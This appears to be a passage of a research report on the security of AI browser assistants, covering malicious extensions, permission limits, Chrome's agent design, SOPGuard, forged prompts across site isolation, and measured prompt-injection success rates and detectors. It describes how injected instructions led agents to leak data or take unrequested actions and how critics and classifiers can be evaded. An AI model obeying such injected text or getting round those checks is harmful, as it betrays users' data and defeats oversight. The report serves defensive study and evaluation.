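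Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez also tested how well antivirus programs recognise malicious extensions. The programs detected only 1% of the extensions that the store had flagged as malware, so a clean antivirus scan is poor evidence that an extension is safe. The test doesn't measure how much malware Google misses, because the sample consisted of extensions that Google had caught. Seetharam and colleagues used a combination of warning signs that can find extensions nobody has reported, but people still have to review the results.

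More recent evidence comes mainly from individual cases, which can't provide an average. Urban VPN collected conversations for just over five months before it left the store. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, a tool for changing the headers of web requests, which had more than 1.6 million installations. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension* (2026) reports that the security company Stripe OLT had found hidden code for collecting browsing history in the official version. The code was inactive, and there was no evidence that it had sent anyone's data anywhere. Automated systems that monitor an extension's behavior have difficulty detecting such code before someone activates it.

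Imitation is also common outside AI products. TechRadar's *Hundreds of fake Chrome VPN extensions impersonating NordVPN, Proton, and more* described a large group of extensions that used the names of well-known VPN services. In November, *Google quietly purged 362 shady Russian Chrome VPN extensions following TechRadar investigation* (Woodhams, 2026) reported that copycats were still getting into the store after Google's removals. Badges have not reliably separated good extensions from bad ones. One of the AITOPIA copies had held a Featured badge, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

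In all these cases, people outside Google reported the problem. The cases show that an extension can pass review, attract millions of users and remain available until an outsider examines it. They can't show what share of malicious submissions Google stops, because extensions it rejects before publication never get users or press coverage.

Google's reviewers also have more work. Mihajlija (2026) reports in *What's new in web extensions* that the number of developers registering each month more than doubled in a year, and that 17% of the extensions created in that time use AI. Bay says the surge in submissions lengthened review times, but that Google has since brought them back to normal. Google now limits each new publisher account to two extensions by default. This should make it harder to publish dozens of copies, but developers can ask for a higher limit and usually get an immediate answer.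 An operator could also open several accounts and hope that Google does not connect them.

### Limiting what an installed extension can reach

If a malicious extension gets through review, permissions determine how much harm it can do. An honest developer can use optional permissions to limit an extension's access. If an attacker later takes over the developer's account, the attacker would have to ask users for any further access. A malicious developer, however, can request every permission at installation or wait until a request seems reasonable.

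Users can also restrict an extension themselves. Chrome lets them choose whether it can read every site it has requested, only certain sites, or only the current site after they click the extension. Someone could, for example, allow an AI sidebar on news sites but keep it away from their bank and their ChatGPT conversations. The browser enforces these limits even if an update makes the extension malicious. Few people are likely to set them, though, since many do not even remember seeing the permission dialogue. Those who choose access on click can also easily share more than they intend, because opening the sidebar while using ChatGPT gives it access to that page.

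A company can block every extension except those on an approved list. The list identifies each extension by its 32-character ID, so a lookalike with a familiar name is blocked. Such a list could have kept the AITOPIA copies out of many of the organisations where Microsoft detected them.

The table applies the three measures to some of the main attacks. It assumes that the company has not approved the attacker's extension by mistake.

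| Attack | Optional permissions | Access to chosen sites only | Company allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITOPIA copies read conversations on ChatGPT | No protection, because the developer can ask for full access at once | Works if the user excludes ChatGPT | Works |
| Urban VPN starts collecting chats after an update | No protection if users have already granted the access | Works if the user has excluded the AI sites | Fails if the company approved the extension before the update |
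| The fake Perplexity extension captures searches | No protection | Fails, because the browser sends searches to whichever search engine is set | Works |
| An extension with access to claude.ai gives Claude orders | Little protection, because one plausible request is enough | Works only if the user excludes claude.ai | Works |
| A web page or email contains hidden instructions | No protection | No protection | No protection |

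Allowlists are the strongest of the three against imitations, but like a user's approval at installation, they also let in later versions of an approved extension. An extension keeps its identifier when its developer updates it, so a company that had approved ModHeader or Urban VPN would have received the later code automatically. Companies can reduce this risk with other Chrome policies, which block extensions that request particular permissions or keep extensions off particular sites. For instance, a company that uses Claude in Chrome could bar other extensions from claude.ai, which would have blocked ClaudeBleed and the forged click while letting staff use those extensions elsewhere.

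Allowlists also take work to maintain, and most people at home have no administrator to do it for them. In 2026, Google began letting developers publish an extension privately to outside organisations that approve it, so employees don't have to search the public store, where they might pick an imitation. Those organisations still have to trust the developer with every later update.

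## Limits on what the assistant may reach and do

When an assistant obeys instructions hidden in a web page or an email, the software around the model can still limit the damage. Vardanyan, who built a commercial browser agent, argues that ordinary code should set those limits, because an attacker can get a model to ignore them. For example, an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce could have network access only to Salesforce and the system it copies from, so it could not send the records to an attacker's site, whatever instructions it read. The software could also remove the inbox from a page before passing the page to the model, so the model would have no private messages to leak.

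This works well for an agent with one job. A general-purpose assistant needs different sites for each request, so something has to decide which ones. A rule in code can also depend on text the page controls. Vardanyan's agent needs the user's confirmation before it clicks anything whose text contains a word such as "delete" or "transfer". A hostile page could avoid that rule by labelling the button differently, as LayerX did to Claude with "Request feedback".

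### Google's design for agents in Chrome

Google's design for Chrome tries to set such limits separately for each task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes it as a series of checks around the planner, the Gemini model that reads pages and chooses the next action. Google assumes that web content can deceive the planner, so other parts of the system decide what it may see and do:

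1. A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the user's task. It puts them into two sets: read-only origins, whose content the planner may receive, and read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type.
2. Chrome sends the planner the relevant pages but leaves out frames from any origin that is not in a set. The user may see an advertisement that the planner never receives.
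3. The planner proposes an action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, approves it or vetoes it according to whether it serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the raw page. After a veto the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.
4. If the action would open a new origin, a variant of the critic first checks that the origin is relevant. The same check applies when a page moves to a new origin by itself.
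5. Before certain actions, Chrome asks the user for a confirmation.

Chrome also checks any web address that the planner generates and allows only known, public ones. Without this check, a manipulated planner could put private data in an address and send that data to an attacker by opening the page.

Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a password from Google Password Manager, which never shows the password to the model. Chrome also tries to pause the agent before purchases, messages and other steps with serious consequences. It then either asks for permission or leaves the last step to the user, which is safer because the agent never takes that step itself.

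Several of these decisions still depend on a model:

| Decision | What makes it |
|---|---|
| Is a new site relevant to the task? | A model that does not receive web content |
| May the planner receive this frame? | Code, once the sets exist |
| Does the action serve the user's goal? | A model that does not receive web content |
| Is this a known, public address? | Code |
| Is this a banking or medical site? | Code, using a list |
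| Is this step serious enough to need a confirmation? | Code and models together |

The critic does not see web content, so an attacker cannot write instructions to it directly. But it may be checking actions proposed by a planner that has been manipulated, and it has less information about the page than the planner does. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, a payment to the attacker's account may seem to match the request. Like Claude's classifier, the critic is of little use against a forged prompt.

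Unlike the full design, the first version tracked only the read-writable set. Parker does not say whether the planner could read any site or only those where it could also act. Either way, Chrome could not yet let the agent read a site without also letting it click there. This may help explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who tested Chrome early in 2026, still found the preconditions for stealing data across origins. Google offers up to $20,000 for a demonstrated breach of these boundaries. Parker gives no figures for how often the critic stops an attack or blocks something the user wanted.

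### Same-origin rules for assistants

Google's sets limit where an agent can go, but an agent that needs to visit two sites may have no reason to carry data between them. In a June 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues proposed a rule against automated flows of data from a page at one origin to a page at another without the user's authorisation. They call a violation "passive" if it happens without an attacker and "proactive" if injected instructions cause it.

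To measure how often violations occur, researchers imitated ten kinds of private site, such as banks, mailboxes and pharmacies, and five kinds of site where an attacker can post or collect text, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In each test, the agent first did an ordinary task that involved private data. The user then gave it another ordinary task on a site from the second group, where hidden instructions told it to write the private data into the page.

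They tested Comet, Atlas and three open-source agents: BrowserOS, SeeAct and VisualWebArena. A person had to run each test of the two commercial products, so there were only three runs for each of the 50 pairs of sites. In total, across the published results, Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%) and Comet in 61–67%, depending on which of three models it used. The agents were most likely to leak data on Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page and a request for information looked normal. Atlas leaked data there in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 12 of 30 on GitHub.

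The agent didn't have to return to the private site, because the data was still in its interaction history. Limiting which sites it could visit would therefore not have helped if the user had asked it to visit both.

The researchers propose SOPGuard, which labels whatever the agent reads with the origin of the page it came from. If the agent calculates or summarises something, the result keeps the labels of all its inputs. Before the agent types a text *x* into a page *w*, SOPGuard compares the set of labels on the text, *O(x)*, with the origin of the page, *o(w)*. The agent may type the text without asking the user only if *O(x)* ⊆ {*o(w)*}, meaning that the text carries no label from another origin. Otherwise the user must approve the transfer.

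The researchers built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, where it reduced the violation rate to zero in the passive and proactive tests. They also compared BrowserOS with and without SOPGuard on ordinary tasks. The table shows the scores with OpenAI's o3 model, out of a perfect score of 1.

| Set of tasks | Score without SOPGuard | Score with SOPGuard | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 0.278 | 0.272 | 2.2% |
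| WebArena-Infinity Hard | 0.400 | 0.412 | 2.7% |
| REAL | 0.534 | 0.528 | 3.3% |
| Their own tasks across several origins | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.8% |

None of the differences in score was statistically significant, and the results with two other models were similar. SOPGuard therefore seems to have little effect on speed or the number of tasks completed, but its extra model calls cost money.

Data can still leak when the violation rate is zero, because a transfer the user approves doesn't count as a violation. An attacker could trigger a transfer and the user could click "Approve". The researchers did not test how often people would do this. They say the approval request names the two sites, but they don't mention it showing the text that would be sent. A user can't judge a request to send data from a mailbox to a shop without knowing whether the data is an order number or a login code.

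SOPGuard also relies on a model, though for a narrower job than Google's critic. The browser supplies the label for each page, which a web page can't forge. But when the agent writes something new, a model has to identify which earlier material it used. Labeling everything the agent writes with every site in its history would be simpler, but it would constantly interrupt the user. The labels chosen by GPT-5.4 and o3 closely matched those of human annotators, with an average overlap of at least 0.955 out of 1 even when the agent had read from ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini did less well. The researchers also tested injections meant to mislead the model about where a text came from. Handwritten injections had almost no effect, but those refined by another model through repeated attempts raised the violation rate slightly.

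SOPGuard's published rule covers text that the agent types into a page. The researchers do not describe a check on the addresses the agent opens, which can also carry data, a risk that Google's design takes into account. SOPGuard also permits any transfer within one origin. It would probably have interrupted Brave's attack on Comet, which moved a code from Gmail to Reddit, but it might not stop an agent from sharing a Google Drive file with a stranger, because that need not move any text between sites.

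### When an attacker controls the page's process

Google's checks and SOPGuard both assume that the rest of the browser works properly. Browsers also have a protection called site isolation, which limits the damage when part of the browser fails. It puts each site's pages in a separate process, a running program with its own memory. If a malicious page exploits a bug to take over its process, the attacker still needs another bug to escape that process and read other sites.

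*Site Isolation is Dead*, a 2026 study by Lee, Keum and colleagues, examined whether this protection still works when an assistant is present. It covered two open-source AI browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven extensions, including Sider, which has 6 million users. All nine handled the user's requests in a trusted process, separate from the processes that draw web pages. But the page processes still had to exchange messages with the trusted one, because the assistant needs to read pages.

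The trusted process did not check where requests came from, so an attacker who had taken over one page's process could send it a forged prompt, a message that looked like a request from the user. Eight of the nine products then did whatever they could normally do for the user, which for some included opening and controlling other sites. The ninth, WebPilot, could only read and summarise particular pages. Site isolation still separated the sites, but the assistant was allowed to cross between them and acted as a confused deputy.

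The page processes could also request data the assistant had stored. The researchers obtained users' API keys, which give access to a paid model service, from seven products, and chat histories from five.

This attack was a demonstration, and it is much harder than leaving a comment on Reddit because the attacker first needs a bug that gives them control of the page's process. Lee and colleagues used known bugs in an old version of Chromium and did not test Comet, Atlas or Claude in Chrome. They count at least one bug that gives this kind of control in Chrome every two months, on average, from 2023 to 2025, but people who update promptly are exposed to each one only briefly.

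They propose four changes:

- The trusted process should accept requests only from the assistant's own panel. The browser records which process sent a message, and a page that an attacker has taken over can't alter that record.
- Page processes should not be able to read the assistant's storage directly.
- When a page process does need stored data, such as a colour setting, the trusted process should send that item and nothing more.
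- A separate check should compare each action with the user's request, in case a web page has deceived the model.

The first three are ordinary code. The panel check is stricter than the one in Claude in Chrome, which also accepted requests from a website. The fourth resembles Google's critic. The planner makes its plan without seeing the web page, and a second model compares each action with the plan, the user's request and earlier actions.

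Lee and colleagues tested this last change on 100 web tasks, using a simple injected instruction to open another address. Before the change, the attack succeeded 89% of the time on BrowserOS and 52% on the extension Nanobrowser. It never succeeded afterward. In BrowserOS, hiding the page from the planner stopped 85 attempts, and the second model stopped the other 15.

With the check, BrowserOS completed 14% of ordinary tasks, down from 20%, so it lost nearly a third of its successes, although they call the effect on performance marginal. Nanobrowser, whose planner already worked without access to the page, went from 27% to 29%. The test was also fairly easy for the check, since opening an unrelated address is an obvious departure from most plans. Unlike Google's critic, as Parker describes it, the second model receives the agent's stated reason for each action. In one example, that reason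 repeated the attacker's excuse about company security policy. The check still caught the attack, but an attacker could try a more persuasive excuse.

BrowserOS fixed the reported problems and later changed its design so that requests now go to a small server on the user's computer. The researchers found that this server also did not check who was sending a request, so a web page could still send forged prompts. The change had made the attack easier, because the page no longer had to take over a process first.

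### Controls in Atlas, Claude in Chrome and Comet

Users of commercial products mostly deal with simpler limits: whether the assistant is signed in to their accounts, which sites it may use, and when it has to ask for permission.

Atlas had the clearest signed-out mode. According to OpenAI's help page, the agent in this mode ignored the cookies already in the browser, so it was not signed in anywhere. It could sign in to an account only with the user's specific approval, according to the launch notes that Willison quoted. An agent without access to Gmail can't leak the user's email, even if an attacker fully deceives it. But a signed-out agent can't do anything that needs an account, and it could still give a false answer or repeat private details from the user's request.

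Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reports that the ChatGPT desktop app took over Atlas's role, with a built-in browser and a cloud browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. The built-in browser can download files, which Atlas's agent could not do. OpenAI says that the built-in browser keeps its sign-ins separate from Chrome's and that ChatGPT asks for permission before it interacts with a website. The separate sign-ins give some of the protection of a signed-out mode until the user signs in to an account in the built-in browser.

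OpenAI moved some of Atlas's features to a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the extension has broad permissions in Chrome, including access to bookmarks and downloads, and OpenAI's own confirmations and site lists restrict how it uses those permissions. Chrome would not enforce those restrictions if OpenAI's software failed to.

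Claude in Chrome works with the accounts already open in the user's browser profile. Its older side panel has a limit similar to Google's sets. In the mode where the user approves actions, Claude first presents a plan listing the websites it will use, and it must ask before visiting any others. The newer panel has no such plan. With manual approval, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow that action once or allow all actions on the site. In the default automatic mode, Claude goes back to asking about each step only if its safety check keeps blocking its actions.

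Anthropic's guide also lists things that Claude may not do in any mode, including making purchases, creating accounts, permanently deleting files and "Completing instructions from emails or web content". The last item describes prompt injection, so that ban can work only if the model recognises the injection, which is the original problem. The guide does not say which of the other bans are enforced in code. It is also unclear about the mode that skips approvals. It says that Claude does not pause to ask in that mode, but also that some actions, such as granting authorisations, need the user's explicit permission in every mode.

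Most of the evidence on Comet comes from attacks, including Wang and colleagues' tests and the two ways Zenity found to bypass Comet's block on local files.

| Control | Atlas, until it closed | ChatGPT's built-in browser | Claude in Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-in accounts | Optional signed-out mode | Separate from the accounts in Chrome | Uses the accounts in the Chrome profile | The main demonstrations used signed-in accounts; a signed-out mode is not established |
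| Sites | The user could allow or block sites | Asks before interacting with a site | A plan in the older panel; approvals by site; lists set by a company | A block on local files; other limits unclear |
| Confirmations | Paused on some sensitive sites until the user was watching | Same rules as other browser tasks in ChatGPT | Depends on the mode | Asks before some actions |

Some confirmations are required before the model reads anything private. Chrome requires the user's confirmation before its agent opens a bank's site. After BioShocking, OpenAI reportedly added a confirmation to Atlas before it reads from signed-in accounts.

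### A worked example: checking a receipt against a shop's page

Suppose a user asks the assistant whether a shop charged them the price shown on its website for a pair of headphones, and the receipt is in Gmail. The assistant needs to read pages from two origins, https://mail.google.com and the shop's, for example https://www.shop.example. It shows the answer in its own panel, so it doesn't need to write to either site.

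If the user has already opened the receipt and the product page, the assistant only needs to read them. If it has to find the receipt, it must type in Gmail's search box and click on a message. In Google's design, that makes Gmail read-writable. The same permission covers the buttons for sending and deleting email, and it applies to the whole mailbox, although the task needs only one message.

A tight limit can also interrupt legitimate tasks. The receipt may link to an invoice on a payment company's site, which is a third origin. The link to the product may pass through a marketing company's address before it reaches the shop. Even https://shop.example, without the "www", is a different origin. Each of these requires another decision by the gating function or another question to the user.

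Suppose the search also finds an attacker's email disguised as a receipt, with hidden instructions for the assistant. The table shows what happens if the assistant obeys those instructions and each limit works as designed. The middle columns show the results with Google's full design, and the last column shows them with SOPGuard alone.

| The instructions tell the assistant to | Both sites read-only | Both sites read-writable | SOPGuard alone |
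|---|---|---|---|
| Open the user's bank | Blocked as irrelevant | Blocked as irrelevant | Allowed, but the user must approve typing bank data into another site |
| Put the text of other emails in a public review on the shop's site | Blocked | The sets allow it; the critic or a confirmation has to stop it | The user must approve it |
| Forward other emails to the attacker | Blocked | The sets allow it; the critic or a confirmation has to stop it | Allowed, because the text and the attacker's address both come from Gmail |
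| Tell the user that the shop owes them a refund, and give a false link for claiming it | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |

Read-only access gives the best protection, and for this task the only inconvenience is that the user has to open two pages. Google's sets and SOPGuard work better together than separately. The sets keep the assistant away from the bank, and SOPGuard catches the transfer from Gmail to the shop. Neither prevents the assistant from forwarding email once it is allowed to click in Gmail. Preventing that depends on the critic, which should flag sending anything as unrelated to comparing prices, and on a confirmation that shows the user the real recipient.

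No limit on which sites the assistant can reach or what actions it can take stops the false refund, because the assistant only has to give its answer. The user could then open the link and enter their card details themselves.

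## How well models and detectors resist injected instructions

If a disguised receipt contains an instruction to promise the user a refund, only the model can refuse, because limits on sites and actions don't stop the assistant from giving an answer. Vendors try to make models harder to deceive by training them to ignore instructions they find in content and by running a separate detector over that content.

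### What training and detectors do

Before releasing a model, Anthropic trains it on simulated web pages that contain injections and rewards it for recognising and refusing them, including those written to sound official or urgent. When a new attack works on a current model, the company adds it to a library used to train later models. During a real task, the model has to apply this training at every step. It can use the user's request and the earlier pages to judge whether an instruction fits the task, but the attacker is trying to persuade that same model.

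A detector checks a page or email after the browser has fetched it and before the assistant acts on it. Anthropic calls its detectors probes. When a probe flags content, Claude receives a warning to treat it with suspicion and, if needed, check with the user, but Anthropic doesn't necessarily block the content. The warning helps only if Claude follows it. Many detectors process the page without access to the user's request. They have to distinguish an attacker's instructions from the ordinary ones common on the web, such as button labels and help text.

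Claude's automatic mode adds a classifier that compares actions with the user's request, much as Google's critic does. An attack then has to get past checks on both the content the model receives and the actions it tries to take.

### Anthropic's figures since the pilot

Anthropic has published success rates for attacks on its browser assistant since the first trial, but it has changed the test several times.

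| Published | Test | Model | Without the added defences | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios | Not specified | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the defences of November 2025 |
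| August 2026 | The same | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| September 2026 | 110 scenarios with ten attempts each | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| September 2026 | The same | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

The August 2025 figures come from Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025). Claude worked in an autonomous mode during the test, so the rates don't reflect the confirmations most users would have seen. The defences included better standing instructions and a ban on some kinds of site, such as financial services. The defences cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0% on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as hidden form fields. Willison (2025) called the overall 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate".

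Both the attacks and the model changed in the three months between the 11.2% and 1.4% results, so the drop doesn't show an eightfold improvement. A fairer comparison in the November results used the older Sonnet 4 model. The automated attacker succeeded 10.7% of the time with the old safeguards and 2.0% with the new ones, so the new safeguards were clearly better at stopping those attacks.

By August 2026, 0% of attacks in the original test succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, even without probes, and the company retired the test. In the replacement test, 16.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the best defences of November 2025. That was about twelve times the 1.4% published nine months earlier, which measured the model's resistance to one particular attacker. Anthropic had also changed its grading and the model's reasoning settings, but the harder attacks probably explain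 most of the difference.

The September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports on tests of the model before release. The same Opus 5 model had a rate of 3.8% in August and 2.09% in September, but the two rates were measured differently. The August rate counted only attacks that reached the model, while in the September scenarios every attack reached it. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable 5.1, announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September results for Fable describe the previous version.

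Of the 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 without safeguards, 29 succeeded, 20 of them against an older model, Opus 4.8. A separate safety filter passes a request to Opus 4.8 when it detects a sensitive subject, such as hacking. This happened in 11% of the attempts, and roughly one in six of those attacks worked. The redirected requests may have contained unusually strong attacks, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models. It does show that a different model from the one named in the product sometimes processes the page.

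The 0% in the last row means that none of 1,100 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If the ten attempts in each scenario were so alike that they count as one, that limit rises to about 2.7%. The testers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, an earlier model, and could not adapt them to the defences in this test. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, a related product, not in the Chrome extension. The result applies only to the automatic mode, because the action classifier runs in that mode.

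### Comparing vendors

Few vendors publish comparable rates for their browser assistants. The closest comparison is a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, whose results Anthropic includes in the system card. It uses 1,804 attacks that people wrote for public competitions and that worked on several models. After 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. The chance was 9.2% for the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

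Claude's lead is large, although Anthropic chose to publish the comparison. Gray Swan tested Claude without its probes, so the probes do not explain the gap. The scenarios cover programming, tool use and control of a computer screen, but none is specifically about a browser assistant. The test also changes over time. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier version, while the same model's rate was 4.8% on a later version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

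### BrowseSafe++

The best public data on detectors comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University. They collected pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, then used an existing detector and a list of suspicious phrases to pick out about 1.1 million candidates. Three language models voted on whether each candidate contained an instruction meant to divert an agent, and 58,036 were judged to contain one.

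After further checks, 32,187 injections from real websites remained, and the researchers added 6,488 from an earlier collection. They kept the wording of each injection but rewrote the page around it to protect people's privacy. They also made a copy of every page without the injection, so a detector can't score well just by learning which kinds of site tend to contain attacks.

The collection provides much stronger evidence than earlier work did that people plant instructions for AI agents on live websites. It doesn't show how many agents obeyed them or whether any user came to harm. It also can't show how common injections are across the web, because the researchers started from pages that already looked suspicious. For the same reason, it will contain few attacks that current models fail to recognise, which probably inflates the scores of every detector tested on it.

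In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. The researchers also prepared each page in four views: its HTML code, a simplified text format called Markdown, the accessibility tree and a screenshot. Different assistants read different views, and the same attack can be harder to recognise in one than in another.

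The researchers asked general-purpose models to find injections and compared them with two small detectors of their own, called BrowseSafe-Guard. The table gives some of the results. Half of the test pages contained an attack, so the share of missed attacks can be calculated from the published accuracy and false alarms.

| Detector | Missed attacks, HTML | False alarms, HTML | Missed attacks, Markdown | False alarms, Markdown |
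|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14% | 3% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 25% | 2% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20% | 4% | 22% | 4% |

The general models either flagged many harmless pages or missed many attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard did better on HTML and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, against at least $18.95 for the leading models. It had the advantage of training on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, so it may do less well on new kinds of attack. Its screenshot version missed 7% of attacks and raised false alarms on 6% of clean pages. The best general model on screenshots, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, missed 17% of attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of clean pages.

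Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because people visit far more harmless pages than hostile ones. Suppose that one page in a thousand contains an injection. Out of 100,000 pages, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks in HTML and wrongly flag about 1,350 clean pages, so 93% of its warnings would be false. GPT-6 Astra would wrongly flag about 14,300. If a product stopped to ask the user at every warning, people would soon learn to click "Continue". Anthropic publishes no false-alarm rate with its results, so it is hard to judge how much work is interrupted to keep its attack success rates low.

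A model can also follow an injection during a task even though it recognises the same injection when asked. The researchers gave 15 models an ordinary task on each attacked page and separately asked them whether the page contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the separate test. Claude Sonnet 5 both followed and flagged the injection on almost 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%. This is a good reason to run the detector as a separate step, provided that the assistant has to act on the result.

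### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test measures how well a defence stops existing attacks. Vendors can train their models on those attacks, which raises scores even if a slightly different wording would still work. A real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again.

*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) was an early attempt to measure how well actual products resist injected instructions. Fuzzing means testing software with large numbers of automatically varied inputs. In Cohen's system, a language model wrote hostile pages, opened them in a real browser and checked whether the assistant clicked a planted link. It used each result to write the next page.

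All the AI browsers and extensions in the study blocked the simple, prepared attacks. By the tenth round of revisions to the attacks, even the best products failed in 58–74% of cases. Summarising a page and answering questions about it were especially risky, with attacks succeeding 73% and 71% of the time. Cohen calls the results preliminary, and they describe products from October 2025. The paper's formula for how quickly attacks improve at evading defences gives 90% by the tenth round, which is hard to reconcile with the reported range. The exact numbers therefore deserve less weight than the contrast between the first and last rounds.

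BrowseSafe++ found the same contrast with newer models. The researchers gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The attacker tried the original injection first, then revised it using feedback on why the previous version had failed. The table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Original injection | After revision | After revision, when the attack had to change something |
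|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

On the original injections, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look equally safe, and both look safer than Claude Sonnet 5. After the injections were revised, Sonnet 5 is clearly the most resistant of the four, so a fixed test would have ranked the models in the wrong order. The last column covers attacks that had to alter files, messages or other data, which were harder to carry out than attacks that only changed the assistant's answer. Chen and colleagues gave their attacker a detailed review of each failure, which an outsider attacking a commercial product would rarely get. An outsider could still practise on their own copy of the product.

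The success of injected instructions against programming agents depends heavily on the attacker's skill. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, and 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts succeeded against the same model in the same scenarios. Probes reduced that rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic considers that this test favors the attacker far more than real conditions do, because the attacker was tested on the same scenarios it had trained on.

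In a December 2025 post, OpenAI described using an automated attacker to harden its Atlas browser. The attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when its attacks worked. It could try an injection in a simulator, examine the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before finalizing it. One attack it found was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

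OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released it to Atlas users. That version detected the resignation email and alerted the user. OpenAI gave no success rate from before or after the update, so its progress can't be compared with Anthropic's. The flaws Zenity exploited in Atlas were still unpatched the following August, according to SecurityWeek, shortly before OpenAI discontinued the browser. The BrowseSafe++ result for GPT-5.5 is newer, but it comes from testing the model without the protections of a finished product.

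### What a 1% success rate means

In November 2025 Anthropic itself warned that a success rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk". If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1%, the result is:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
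| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

An attacker who can send an assistant a hundred different emails would probably succeed if each attempt were independent. But resending a failed email will usually fail again, because the model and its defences are the same. In Anthropic's September test, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards. If the ten attempts per scenario had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in about 26 of the 110 scenarios. Attacks worked in only 10, because the successes were concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios.

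An attacker who learns can do better or worse than the formula predicts. The original injections in BrowseSafe++ worked on GPT-5.5 in 0.49% of tasks, which would give a 27% chance of success over 64 independent attempts, but the attacker reached 65%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the formula predicts 73%, and the attacker reached 31%. The formula is useful as a warning that a small success rate can add up over many attempts, but it can't forecast how well a particular product will resist attack. Repeated attempts also give the vendor more chances to notice the attack and block it.

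A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which victim falls for the trick. If someone emails a thousand people whose assistants each have a 1% chance of obeying the message, the expected number of victims is ten, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But many of those assistants will use the same model, so it may be more likely that almost none obey or that a great many do.

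### Attacks that these defences do not cover

Training and detectors are meant to stop attacks that arrive in content the assistant reads. This includes Brave's Reddit comment, the pages that Trail of Bits built, the emails and invitations in PleaseFix, and the puzzle in BioShocking. It also includes hidden instructions that a malicious extension adds to a page, since the assistant reads them as part of the page. It is less certain whether these defenses cover the false entries that Zenity planted in the browsing history, because a detector that scans only pages and emails would not check them.

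Some hostile content contains no instructions. An email may state that a shop owes the user a refund and give a link for claiming it. A detector trained to find commands may have nothing to flag, and an assistant can repeat the claim without following an injected instruction. LayerX's relabelled "Request feedback" button poses the same difficulty because it looks like any other button.

Forged prompts avoid both the probes that scan web content and the training to distrust it, because the attacker's text reaches the model as the user's own request. This happened in Man-in-the-Prompt, ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed and the prompt forcing used in BragJack. Neither Anthropic's success rates nor those in BrowseSafe++ include such attacks.

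A model's resistance matters even less when the attacker doesn't need to deceive the assistant. Refusing every injected instruction would not have weakened SquareX's fake sidebar, EviLLM's swapped code, Unit 42's takeover of the Gemini panel or the AITOPIA copies' theft of conversations.
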